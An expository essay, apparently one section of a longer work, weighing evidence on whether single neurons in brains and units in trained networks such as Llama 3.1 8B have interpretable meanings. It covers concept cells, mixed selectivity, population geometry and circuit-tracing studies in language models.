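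Restricting the hypothesis to familiar categories answers some objections. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that face-selective neurons in monkeys each measure one dimension of a 50-dimensional space of faces, so a pattern across about 200 of them encodes a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers replies that the monkeys had never met the people in the pictures, and that nobody had predicted single cells for strangers. Another objection is that the brain has too few neurons to have one for every object a person might see. Plaut and McClelland ask whether McClelland has a neuron for one particular tulip on his dining table. According to Bowers, a neuron for tulips in general is enough, unless McClelland can tell that tulip from the others.

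Plaut and McClelland make a further argument, about what counts as one thing, that doesn't depend on the number of neurons. People can tell buttered toast from dry toast, and one kind of bread from another, when the difference matters. A single unit for toast would respond to all of these in the same way, and adding units for the subtypes would leave the same problem with still finer differences. If each remembered slice instead has its own unit, and many of these units together recognise the next slice, then knowledge of what toast looks like is distributed. Bowers suggests that neurons at lower levels of the visual system represent the differences between one tulip and another. On this view, a single unit represents the category, but a distributed code represents the details. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, similarly concluded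 that a code with grandmother cells can be efficient, but only alongside other cells with a distributed code for the input.

Plaut and McClelland also question whether recordings of activity are the right evidence, because they take Bowers's claim to be about where knowledge is stored. In their example of a reading model, the knowledge that the four letters of "time" form a word is stored only in the connections of one word unit, so deleting that unit would remove that knowledge from the model. They argue that which units become active is a separate question, since either local or distributed knowledge can cause distributed activity. They add that Bowers's hypothesis concerns the visual recognition of faces, words and objects, so hippocampal neurons don't bear on it directly.

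Their simplest objection is that a neuron that seems selective might also respond to pictures the experimenters didn't show. In a study by Young and Yamane, one of 850 neurons in the temporal lobe of monkeys responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. That neuron might also respond to some faces outside the set. A defender of local codes could say that the other 849 neurons are for faces outside the set, but the same reasoning allows the selective neuron to respond to some of those faces too.

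### The sampling argument

Statistics can turn this objection into an estimate. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analysed the 2005 data from 1,425 units, recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and others used this analysis two years later to argue that the code is sparse but does not consist of grandmother cells.

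A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures. Suppose that an adult recognises 10,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. The expected number of responses per session is then 42 × 88 / 10,000, or 0.37, which is about one response in every three sessions. It is lower still if the adult recognises 30,000 things. An average session actually had 7.9 responsive units, and 16.4 of the pictures made at least one unit respond. So many responses to so few pictures suggest that each neuron responds to many things and that many neurons respond to each thing. Redundant copies of a grandmother cell would not change this calculation, because each neuron's one preferred thing would still be unlikely to appear among the pictures.

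To estimate how many things, let $a$ be the share of all familiar things to which a neuron responds. If the neuron responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, and every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the probability density for the fraction of things it responds to peaks at 1%, but 95% of the probability lies between roughly 0.2% and 5%. Out of 10,000 familiar things, the neuron might respond to twenty or to five hundred. Because one neuron provides so little evidence, Waydo and colleagues combined all the units in a session, including those that never responded, and then averaged over the sessions. When they defined a response as firing at least five standard deviations above baseline, the averaged density peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%.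 With a threshold of three standard deviations, the mean rose to 1.2%.

The table shows what the stricter estimates imply if the medial temporal lobe has a billion neurons and an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things.

| Share of things to which a neuron responds | Neurons per thing | Things per neuron | Expected responses per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| one thing each (0.003–0.01%) | 33,000–100,000 | 1 | 0.1–0.4 |
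| 0.23% | 2.3 million | 23–69 | 9 |
| 0.54% | 5.4 million | 54–162 | 20 |

Waydo and colleagues round the last row to 5 million neurons per thing and 50–150 things per neuron. (The 2014 review by Rey and colleagues cites the same analysis for a lower figure, under a million neurons per concept, while their 2020 paper uses a share of 0.2%, or two million.)

Bowers once suggested that the 50–150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate is of distinct things. If a neuron responded to only one thing, and that thing were 0.2% of the total, there could be only 500 things, which they consider far too few.

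For a memory system, however, 500 might be enough. Waydo and colleagues mention that these neurons might signal how recent or familiar something is. Each might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the system is currently tracking. Some of the evidence in the 2014 review fits this interpretation. Pictures of relatives, and of researchers the patients had only just met, were the most likely to produce responses. One neuron fired to pictures of Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding. If this interpretation is right, the code could be close to local at any given time, although what a neuron represents might later change.

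Silent neurons are another weakness of the estimate. According to Waydo and colleagues, a common type of electrode may have 120–140 hippocampal neurons within range, yet researchers usually isolate between one and five. If all the others belong to the code but respond only to things outside the set, the average share falls about fortyfold, from 0.54% to roughly 0.01%, the share expected if each neuron responds to one thing. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds, though the silent neurons may instead have some other function.

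The neurons that did respond are a more direct problem for local coding. Sessions averaged 16.4 effective pictures and 7.9 responsive units, so the average responsive unit must have responded to at least two pictures. The statistical model had predicted twice as many responsive units, each responding to fewer pictures, so neurons probably differ in how widely they respond. In the 2020 experiment, 7 of the 35 responsive units responded to more than one person. When a neuron responds to two things, they are often related. The 2014 review lists neurons that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow, to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa.

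Rey and colleagues compared their results with an earlier set of neurons that had responded to pictures of different people or things. The two responses differed significantly in strength in only 14% of pairs, so most pairs gave no clear sign that the second response was the weaker response to similar things that Bowers allows. For most of these neurons, the recordings therefore give no sign of a firing threshold that would separate one preferred thing from its associates.

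### Regions of a feature space

More recent studies use larger sets of pictures and look for broader patterns of response than a preference for a single item. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed patients 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories such as dogs, fungi and furniture. They first recorded from larger electrodes in the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area that sends signals to the medial temporal lobe. Activity there varied continuously with features that an artificial neural network extracted from the photographs. The researchers reduced this variation to a two-dimensional map, with one axis running roughly from natural to artificial objects and the other reflecting whether the objects were animate.

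They then plotted the firing of 928 medial temporal neurons on this map and looked for regions where a neuron fired more than chance would predict. They found such a region for 106 neurons (11%), compared with the 46 or so expected from a 5% false-positive rate. On average, a region contained 20 to 30 photographs from 10 to 15 categories, so it typically included only about two of the ten photographs from each of those categories. The researchers found similar regions in a second experiment, with 487 neurons and 50 photographs in each of ten categories.

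Region coding could explain how a graded, dense code in one area produces a sparse code in the next. It would also explain why a single neuron responds to several related things, since these would be neighbours on the map. But most of the neurons had no detectable region, and two dimensions can capture only part of what makes objects similar. The photographs were also generic, so the study does not test whether neurons that respond to familiar individuals work the same way.

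In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 medial temporal units in 25 patients. Classifiers trained on the units' combined activity could identify the category of pictures that were not in the training data. Pictures from one category must therefore produce related patterns, which they would not do in a random sparse code.

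In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, She, Moore and colleagues (2025) recorded 721 neurons in 24 patients, who had to remember a picture for a few seconds and pick it out from several others. For each patient, a classifier used the timing of spikes to predict whether the picture showed an animal, a building, a plant, a tool or a vehicle. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average scores for the five categories ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. They fell to nearly zero when the researchers used spikes from before the picture appeared. About 70–80% of the neurons contributed to decoding a given category, but each was informative during only 20–30% of the two-second window. Predictions based on the total number of spikes in the window were no better than chance.

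She and her colleagues conclude that the hippocampus encodes categories in a distributed way. But the 70–80% figure is compatible with concept cells, because it includes every neuron to which the classifier gave any weight, and a neuron that fired for only a few vehicles would still help to detect vehicles. The experiment also doesn't show that other parts of the brain decode categories from the same spikes.

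### What a neuron's name leaves out

The name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" may perfectly summarise a unit's responses to the test pictures but still be a poor explanation of the unit, judged by how well it predicts new examples. If the unit responds to 54 things, the lowest number in the last row of the table, and the patient comes across all of them equally often, the name will be right only about 2% of the time when the unit fires in daily life.

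The brain could still identify Jennifer Aniston from the whole group of active neurons. If two unrelated things each activate a random 0.54% of a billion neurons, the two groups of 5.4 million share only about 29,000 neurons. Each group therefore identifies one thing almost unambiguously, even though every neuron in it also responds to dozens of others. Such a code is sparse, nearly discrete and distributed. With this code, an experimenter who shows a hundred pictures can find many neurons that seem to have one meaning each. In an artificial network, units that respond to several unrelated things would be called polysemantic.

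The name given to a neuron can also misdescribe what makes it fire. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of these neurons also fired, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the task required the patient to compare those pictures with the neuron's preferred concept. It would be wrong to describe such a neuron as one that "responds to pictures of Jennifer Aniston", because it also fires when the patient looks at someone else and has to think of her.

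## Recordings from large populations of neurons

Concept neurons that also fire when a task calls for a comparison have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to a combination of picture and task. Newer probes, which record from hundreds of neurons at once, have revealed this mixing across much of the cortex. A mixed neuron, like a unit in any distributed code, "doesn't mean anything by itself" (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016). But mixing has advantages, which may explain why it is so common.

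### Why mixed neurons help a linear readout

Suppose a mouse in a maze sees a black or white cue, remembers it, and then sees a black or white test pattern. It must turn left if the two match and right if they differ. The rule for turning right is an "exclusive or", because it applies when exactly one of the two is white.

| Cue | Test | Unit A (white cue) | Unit B (white test) | Unit C (both white) | Correct turn | A + B − 2C |
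|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 0 | 0 | 0 | left | 0 |
| white | black | 1 | 0 | 0 | right | 1 |
| black | white | 0 | 1 | 0 | right | 1 |
| white | white | 1 | 1 | 1 | left | 0 |

A linear readout of units A and B can't separate right turns from left turns. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, its outputs are $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the two right turns, and 0 and $w_A + w_B$ for the two left turns. Both pairs have the same total, so the right-turn outputs can't both be higher than both left-turn outputs. Adding a unit that fired in proportion to A + B wouldn't help, because the readout can already compute that sum. Adding unit C makes the separation possible because C responds only when A and B are both active, so A + B − 2C is 1 for every right turn and 0 for every left turn.

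*Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference in terms of dimensions. Linear mixing, as in A + B, adds no dimension to the population's activity, but nonlinear mixing, as in C, can. With A and B alone, the four situations are the corners of a square. With C, they are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups. The mouse could then learn any other rule about the same patterns by changing only the readout weights.

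*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports recordings from a task of this kind. Neurons with information about the exclusive or were spread across the posterior cortex, more densely in some areas than in others, and some fired on only one type of trial, much like unit C. A relatively small number of cells represented the correct direction accurately. Unit C has a simple description, "white cue, then white test", so nonlinear mixing doesn't in itself make a neuron uninterpretable, but it becomes difficult to name what each neuron represents when every neuron mixes many variables in its own proportions.

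Rigotti and colleagues found that more disorderly kind of mixing in monkeys, in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and, after a delay, had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it by looking at the objects in the right order. The researchers could decode each aspect of the task from neurons in the prefrontal cortex, even after altering the data so that no single neuron distinguished that aspect on average. This is possible because a neuron with no overall preference for recall or recognition may still prefer recall for some objects and recognition for others.

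The number of dimensions was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell sharply when they made mistakes, although the researchers could still decode the objects from the recordings. This links nonlinear mixing to performance, but the researchers didn't disrupt the mixing to test whether that caused mistakes.

### Mixing and noise

Mixed codes also resist noise, even where the task doesn't need a flexible readout. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes for stimuli with $K$ features, such as shape and colour. In a code of order $O$, each neuron responds to one combination of values of $O$ features. Order 1 is pure selectivity, with neurons for "red" and "square", while order 2 has neurons for "red square" and "blue triangle". Noise causes errors most easily between the two stimuli with the most similar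 patterns. If $\Delta$ is the distance between those patterns and $P$ is the energy of each pattern (the squared activity summed over all neurons), then

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K}.$$

In the pure code, a red square activates two neurons, which gives an energy of 2. Changing it to a red triangle switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance between the two patterns is also 2. The mixed code has the same squared distance but activates only one neuron, so its energy is 1. If both codes use the same energy, the closest patterns in the mixed code are therefore about 1.4 times as far apart as those in the pure code. Johnston and colleagues calculate that mixed codes often make orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes.

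The fully mixed code needs a larger population. For six features with ten values each, it needs a million neurons, while the pure code needs 60. The fully mixed code is also a local code for combinations, because one neuron fires for each stimulus. But Johnston and colleagues point out that its resistance to noise comes from its dimensionality, not its sparsity. Rotating the code so that almost every neuron responds to every stimulus leaves all the distances unchanged. Noise resistance alone is therefore no reason to prefer the more readable, unrotated code, although the circuits for a rotated code may be more complicated.

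### Do cortical neurons fall into types?

If mixing is so useful, specialised neurons might be rare. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for them in recordings of about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. Earlier studies had conflicting results that were hard to compare because they used different animals, tasks and brain regions. In this study, all the mice did the same task for the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium. A pattern appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a water reward. The pattern appeared on the left in 80% of trials in some blocks, and on the right in 80% of trials in others.

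The researchers first fitted a model that predicted each neuron's firing from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. They represented each neuron as a point in an eight-dimensional space, using its sensitivity to each variable as a coordinate. A brain region is "categorical" if its points form separate clumps of neurons with similar responses.

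The researchers grouped the neurons with k-means, a standard algorithm that can find false clumps because it divides any cloud of points into groups, whether or not the cloud has gaps. They therefore scored how much closer each neuron was to its own group than to the nearest other group, and ran the same procedure on artificial neurons drawn from a single smooth cloud with the same average and the same correlations between variables as the real data. They counted a score as evidence of types only if it was clearly above the scores of many such clouds. In a prefrontal region, k-means found one group that seemed to specialise in whisker movement and another that seemed to specialise in the pattern's side and the mouse's choice, but the region scored no better than the artificial clouds.

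Within single regions, only three areas passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory area, which processes touch. All three are among the first cortical areas to receive sensory information. Clustering declined from these areas towards regions associated with cognition. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found a compatible difference in macaques, whose prefrontal cortex had more nonlinearly mixed neurons than their parietal cortex.

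Clusters reappeared when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from the whole cortex, even when they left out the three clustered areas. So different regions tend to respond differently, while neurons within each region vary without falling into types. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, an announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, which shows clear regional blocs from a distance and mixed opinions close up.

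Even in the three categorical areas, the clusters overlapped considerably, and one group in the primary visual area responded to a combination of side, contrast and choice. Knowing a neuron's type would therefore give some information about its responses, but not a one-word label.

### Diversity and separability

Posani and colleagues also worked out why types might be costly. If a region's neurons fell into three groups and every neuron in a group responded identically, the region would behave like three large neurons. Its activity could vary in at most three dimensions, however many neurons it had. Real groups are looser. For $k$ groups at random positions and $M$ experimental conditions, the theory gives a maximum dimensionality of

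$$\frac{M\,k\,(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1+M+k\,(1+\sigma^2)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of responses within a group compared with the spread between group centres. Dimensionality here means the participation ratio, which counts directions in activity space but gives little weight to those along which activity barely varies. Three perfectly tight groups and 16 conditions give a maximum of 2.4. If the spread within groups equals the spread between them, the maximum rises to 6.6. In the recordings, dimensionality did rise as clustering fell, and the formula predicted its size fairly well.

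The researchers then tested separability, which is how many ways a linear readout can divide the conditions. They defined 16 conditions by combining the pattern's side, its contrast, the type of block and the amount of whisker movement. For each region, they merged any conditions that its activity didn't distinguish, which left between 5 and 16. They then trained linear classifiers on 200 random divisions of the remaining conditions. In nearly every region, the classifiers succeeded on more than 90% of the divisions.

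Sixteen conditions can be divided into equal halves in 6,435 ways, most of them useless to a mouse, so this is a lot of flexibility. The standard was lenient, however, because a classifier only had to be right on 65% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and the merging had already removed the distinctions a region didn't encode. Posani and colleagues add that random nonlinear connections can produce high dimensionality without any learning, so here too a successful readout doesn't show that the brain uses these distinctions. The conditions were about as separable in the three clustered areas as in the rest, so moderate specialisation didn't reduce this flexibility.

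CNRS's *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), the summary of a talk on the study, concludes that cortical circuits prioritise diversity over categories. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one species and one fairly simple task, which the mice had often practised well past mastery. Posani and colleagues cite work by Dubreuil and colleagues on artificial recurrent networks, in which complex tasks required groups of specialised units but simple tasks didn't. The wheel-turning task also gave the mice little occasion to use anything like a concept cell.

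The results also depend on the choice of variables. A neuron that responds only to something outside the list of eight could look unselective, or drop out of the analysis because the model predicted its firing poorly. On average, the model explained about 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity from trial to trial. Some of the rest was noise, but some may reflect variables that nobody measured. Only about twenty of the 43 regions had the 50 well-predicted neurons that the test for types required.

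### Evidence for specialised neurons and privileged axes

In 2019, however, Hirokawa and colleagues reported that neurons in the frontal cortex of rats fall into types that each encode a single decision variable, such as confidence, and a 2021 study supported them. Posani and colleagues modelled the smooth cloud they used for comparison on Hirokawa's test, so the choice of comparison probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the two groups studied different species and used different tasks.

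Liam Paninski, a senior researcher on the mouse study, suggests another reason in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Studies that report specialists have typically used a single electrode, which can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to many things. A mixed population should also contain a few apparent specialists. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes mixed selectivity as a continuous spectrum in which each cell mixes variables in different proportions, and in some cells one variable will happen to dominate.

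A different challenge comes from research on whether a network's axes, one for each unit, are arbitrary. If rotating them made no difference to a brain, we would have no reason to expect individual units in one brain to match those in another. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between artificial networks and the brain systems for the same sense. In their analyses, these shared axes also kept fewer neurons active and needed less wiring to the next stage.

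In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether privileged axes help a network perform better. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate whichever layer the researchers chose, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. The likely cause is the nonlinear function applied to each unit. But the comparison is with networks pushed away from the reference axes, and that push may itself interfere with learning.

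*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically for the same convergence, claiming that networks with no redundant parts must share axes if they solve a sufficiently hard task, because so few solutions are possible. Most networks in use have many spare units, so the argument does not apply to them.

These results conflict with the mouse study less than they seem to, because much of the evidence from human brains comes from functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. Posani and colleagues note that Khosla's group found shared axes at this large scale, where the mouse cortex was also organised, but found no such structure inside individual category-selective regions in preliminary work. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) likewise uses a sparse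 decomposition to find components that differ between the three main visual pathways.

A shared axis need not represent a category, though. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports interpretable dimensions in functional MRI data, some of which follow categories while others vary continuously. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes individual neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, whose responses vary gradually between their least and most activating images. A person could describe such a neuron by what activates it least and most, without dividing its responses into discrete steps.

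### The head-direction ring

The head-direction system is the strongest counterexample to the claim that people can only explain discrete codes. Taube, Muller and Ranck described head-direction cells in rats in 1990. Wherever the animal is, each cell fires most when the head points in the cell's preferred direction, and less and less as the head turns away.

A simplified version with four units shows how to read such a code. The units prefer north, east, south and west, and each has an activity of 1 plus the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the head's direction. When the head points 30 degrees east of north, the activities are 1.87, 1.5, 0.13 and 0.5. North minus south is 1.73, and east minus west is 1. Plotting the first difference on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal axis gives a point on a circle, 30 degrees clockwise from north. As the head turns,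 the point moves around the circle by the same angle.

The north unit's activity alone doesn't determine the direction, because it is also 1.87 when the head points 30 degrees west of north. The code is graded and distributed across four units, all of them active, but anyone who has used a compass can understand it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues confirmed in 2019 that real head-direction cells in mice behave this way. They fitted a curve to the cells' joint activity without using data on where the mice were facing. The curve was a ring, and the position of the activity along it tracked the measured head direction. The ring persisted during REM sleep, when head turns could not have produced it. In fruit flies, where the corresponding neurons are physically arranged in a ring, Kim and colleagues (2017) used light to activate a new spot, and the existing peak of activity moved there. The compass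 account is therefore understandable and also correctly predicts the effect of an intervention.

Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal explores, provide a two-dimensional version. Gardner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the joint activity of grid cells forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *How high is 'high'?* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that distances along the torus match distances in physical space.

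Head-direction cells are nearly readable one at a time, since each has a preferred direction, and a defender of the thesis could point to this. But a precise reading still takes several cells, and it does not require discrete activity. A more serious limit on the counterexample is that the head-direction system represents a single variable, which people can already name and measure with a familiar instrument. The cortical regions in the mouse study mixed many variables, and no one has found a similarly simple description of them.

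Neural activity that spans many linear dimensions may still be describable with a few variables. An essay on dimensionality in The Transmitter compares neural activity to a printed sheet folded into a paper crane. Linear methods reveal the crane's three-dimensional shape, but reading the text requires unfolding the sheet back into two dimensions. A ring of neural states can be folded in the same way. If each of 360 cells fired for only one degree of direction, the ring would span hundreds of linear dimensions, but a single angle would still describe every state.

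### From naming cells to describing geometry

Neuroscientists have been able to study neurons they used to ignore by describing the arrangement of population activity instead of labelling cells. Stefano Fusi, another senior researcher on the mouse study, told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that the field had for decades discarded neurons whose responses nobody could understand. Geometry also lets researchers compare brains even when neurons in one have no obvious counterparts in the other. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, explain that researchers can measure how far apart two stimuli are in each system's activity, then compare those distances across people, species and computer models.

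The same abstraction hides what individual neurons do because it treats a code and its rotated version as equivalent. Khosla and colleagues object to standard population measures for this reason.

Researchers also need information beyond the recordings to interpret the geometry of neural activity. Posani and colleagues could describe how activity separated 16 conditions because they had defined the conditions beforehand, and Chaudhuri and colleagues could identify their ring as a representation of head direction only after comparing it with the directions the mice's heads faced. Geometry is harder to test by intervention, too, because an experimenter can silence the cells of a named type but would have to change each neuron's activity by a different amount to test a direction that runs through thousands of mixed neurons.

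## What single units in trained networks show

Experimenters have far more control over artificial networks than over brains. They can read every unit exactly, set it to any value and rerun the same input, so they can test how much a network depends on the units that people can interpret. Early studies of image classifiers found many interpretable units but little sign that overall accuracy depended on them. In 2026, researchers studying language models found stronger evidence that networks depend on interpretable units, partly because they looked at different units.

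### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2023

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted how many units in an image classifier match a human concept. They used about 60,000 images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions labelled as, say, "lamp". The unit counted as a lamp detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area covered by the two sets of regions. This standard is lenient, since a unit could pass even if most of the area it marked contained no lamps.

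The researchers then rotated the axes of a layer with 256 units, replacing each activation with a random mixture of all 256. About 80% fewer concepts had a detector afterwards, so an arbitrary set of axes would not produce the original match between units and concepts. Accuracy stayed the same because the next layer could undo the rotation. Bau and colleagues concluded that a layer can support accurate classification without interpretable units. But the rotation changed only the axes along which they read the layer, after the network had learned its features with a nonlinear function acting on the original units. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network would have learned as well without interpretable units.

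Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation instead. They set units to zero, measured the drop in accuracy, and compared it with each unit's class selectivity:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones. A "cat unit" might therefore be the easiest to explain without being especially important to the network.

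Part of this result comes from averaging over classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on one class out of 1,000, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it helps predict how much the unit matters to individual classes.

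Ablation also can't show whether a network could have learned its task without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. Penalising it improved one network's test accuracy by more than two percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. On another image set, CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Rewarding selectivity made every network less accurate.

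These classifiers did not need units that each respond to one class, but a unit can detect something nameable without being class-selective. A wheel detector, for example, responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it scores low on class selectivity even though what it detects is easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos therefore did not show that networks can do without nameable units.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an experiment on how well people can predict what units respond to. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine models. None of the newer or larger models had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet,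 a classifier from 2014, and some of the latest models had units that were harder to predict. Better performance evidently doesn't by itself make units more readable. The experiment tested only readability, however, and a unit that people can't predict may be as important to the model as one they can.

### Activations and outputs in a language model

None of these studies traced a circuit, meaning a group of units and their connections that produces one particular answer. Most recent work on circuits in language models has replaced the model's own units with the latents of sparse autoencoders or similar dictionaries, because researchers assumed that the units are too polysemantic and that each feature involves too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers assumed this partly because they had tested the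 wrong units.

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word position separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues mainly studied, the MLP computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

The input $x$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The MLP forms two sets of 14,336 weighted sums from it, applies SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to the first set, and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. The 14,336 products, $h$, are the MLP activations. The last matrix mixes all of them into 4,096 MLP outputs, $m$. Because a nonlinear function acts on each entry of $h$ but not of $m$, there is reason to expect training to line features up with individual activations but not with individual outputs. Yet according to Arora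 and colleagues, earlier studies had compared learned dictionaries with the MLP outputs.

They tested both on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two verbs. They estimated how much each unit contributed to this difference, using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for each of four templates, and selected the units with the highest estimates as the circuit. They then evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs per template, ablating units by fixing them at their average activation over the data.

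Let $L(C)$ be the average lead of the correct verb when the researchers ablate every unit outside circuit $C$. $L(\overline{C})$ is the lead when they ablate the circuit itself and keep the rest, $L(\varnothing)$ is the lead when they ablate everything, and $L(M)$ is the lead in the intact model. The two measures are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{L(\overline{C})-L(\varnothing)}{L(M)-L(\varnothing)}.$$

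Suppose the lead is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that produces a lead of 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the other units produce a lead of 0.4 without the circuit, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means little of the behaviour survives outside the circuit.

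Circuits of MLP activations were roughly a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. Using activations instead of outputs closed much of the gap between units and sparse autoencoder latents. Estimating each unit's contribution with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients, closed the rest. Integrated gradients varies each activation in steps and averages the model's sensitivity to it. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their values for the current input, so it needs only one backward pass to divide the output among the units. With RelP, about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

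Arora and colleagues count a unit separately at each word position, so a five-word sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, and the circuit's 200 units are about one in 11,000 of them. Those units account for something fairly narrow, the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The attention blocks keep running, and ablated units keep their average activation, which preserves much of what the sentences have in common. A circuit that had to produce the whole sentence would need many more units.

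Many of the units also respond to features relevant to the task. In a circuit of 500 units for sentences like the one about secretaries, units in the middle layers mostly indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, and units in the last layers indicate which form of the verb comes next. One unit responds to plurals in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and Russian adjectives with plural endings.

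### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment looked for the intermediate steps of a simple inference. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 units that contributed strongly to the answer in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Using automatically generated descriptions, they selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found the same six categories in a different model, using a learned dictionary.

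They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" units made the model answer with the capitals of other states, as expected if those units carry the intermediate step. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" unit in layer 23 was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital for most of a set of 50 such questions.

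This is stronger evidence than a set of labels, because the labels predicted the effects of interventions. It also doesn't depend on discrete activations, since the units take graded values and the researchers varied the layer 23 unit in steps from zero to twice its normal strength. But they chose the 23 units because their descriptions made sense, and left 234 others with high contributions unexplained. The descriptions also needed interpretation. One of the "say Austin" units was labeled "words ending in 'un'", and one of the "Dallas" units responded mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

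### What a unit's name covers

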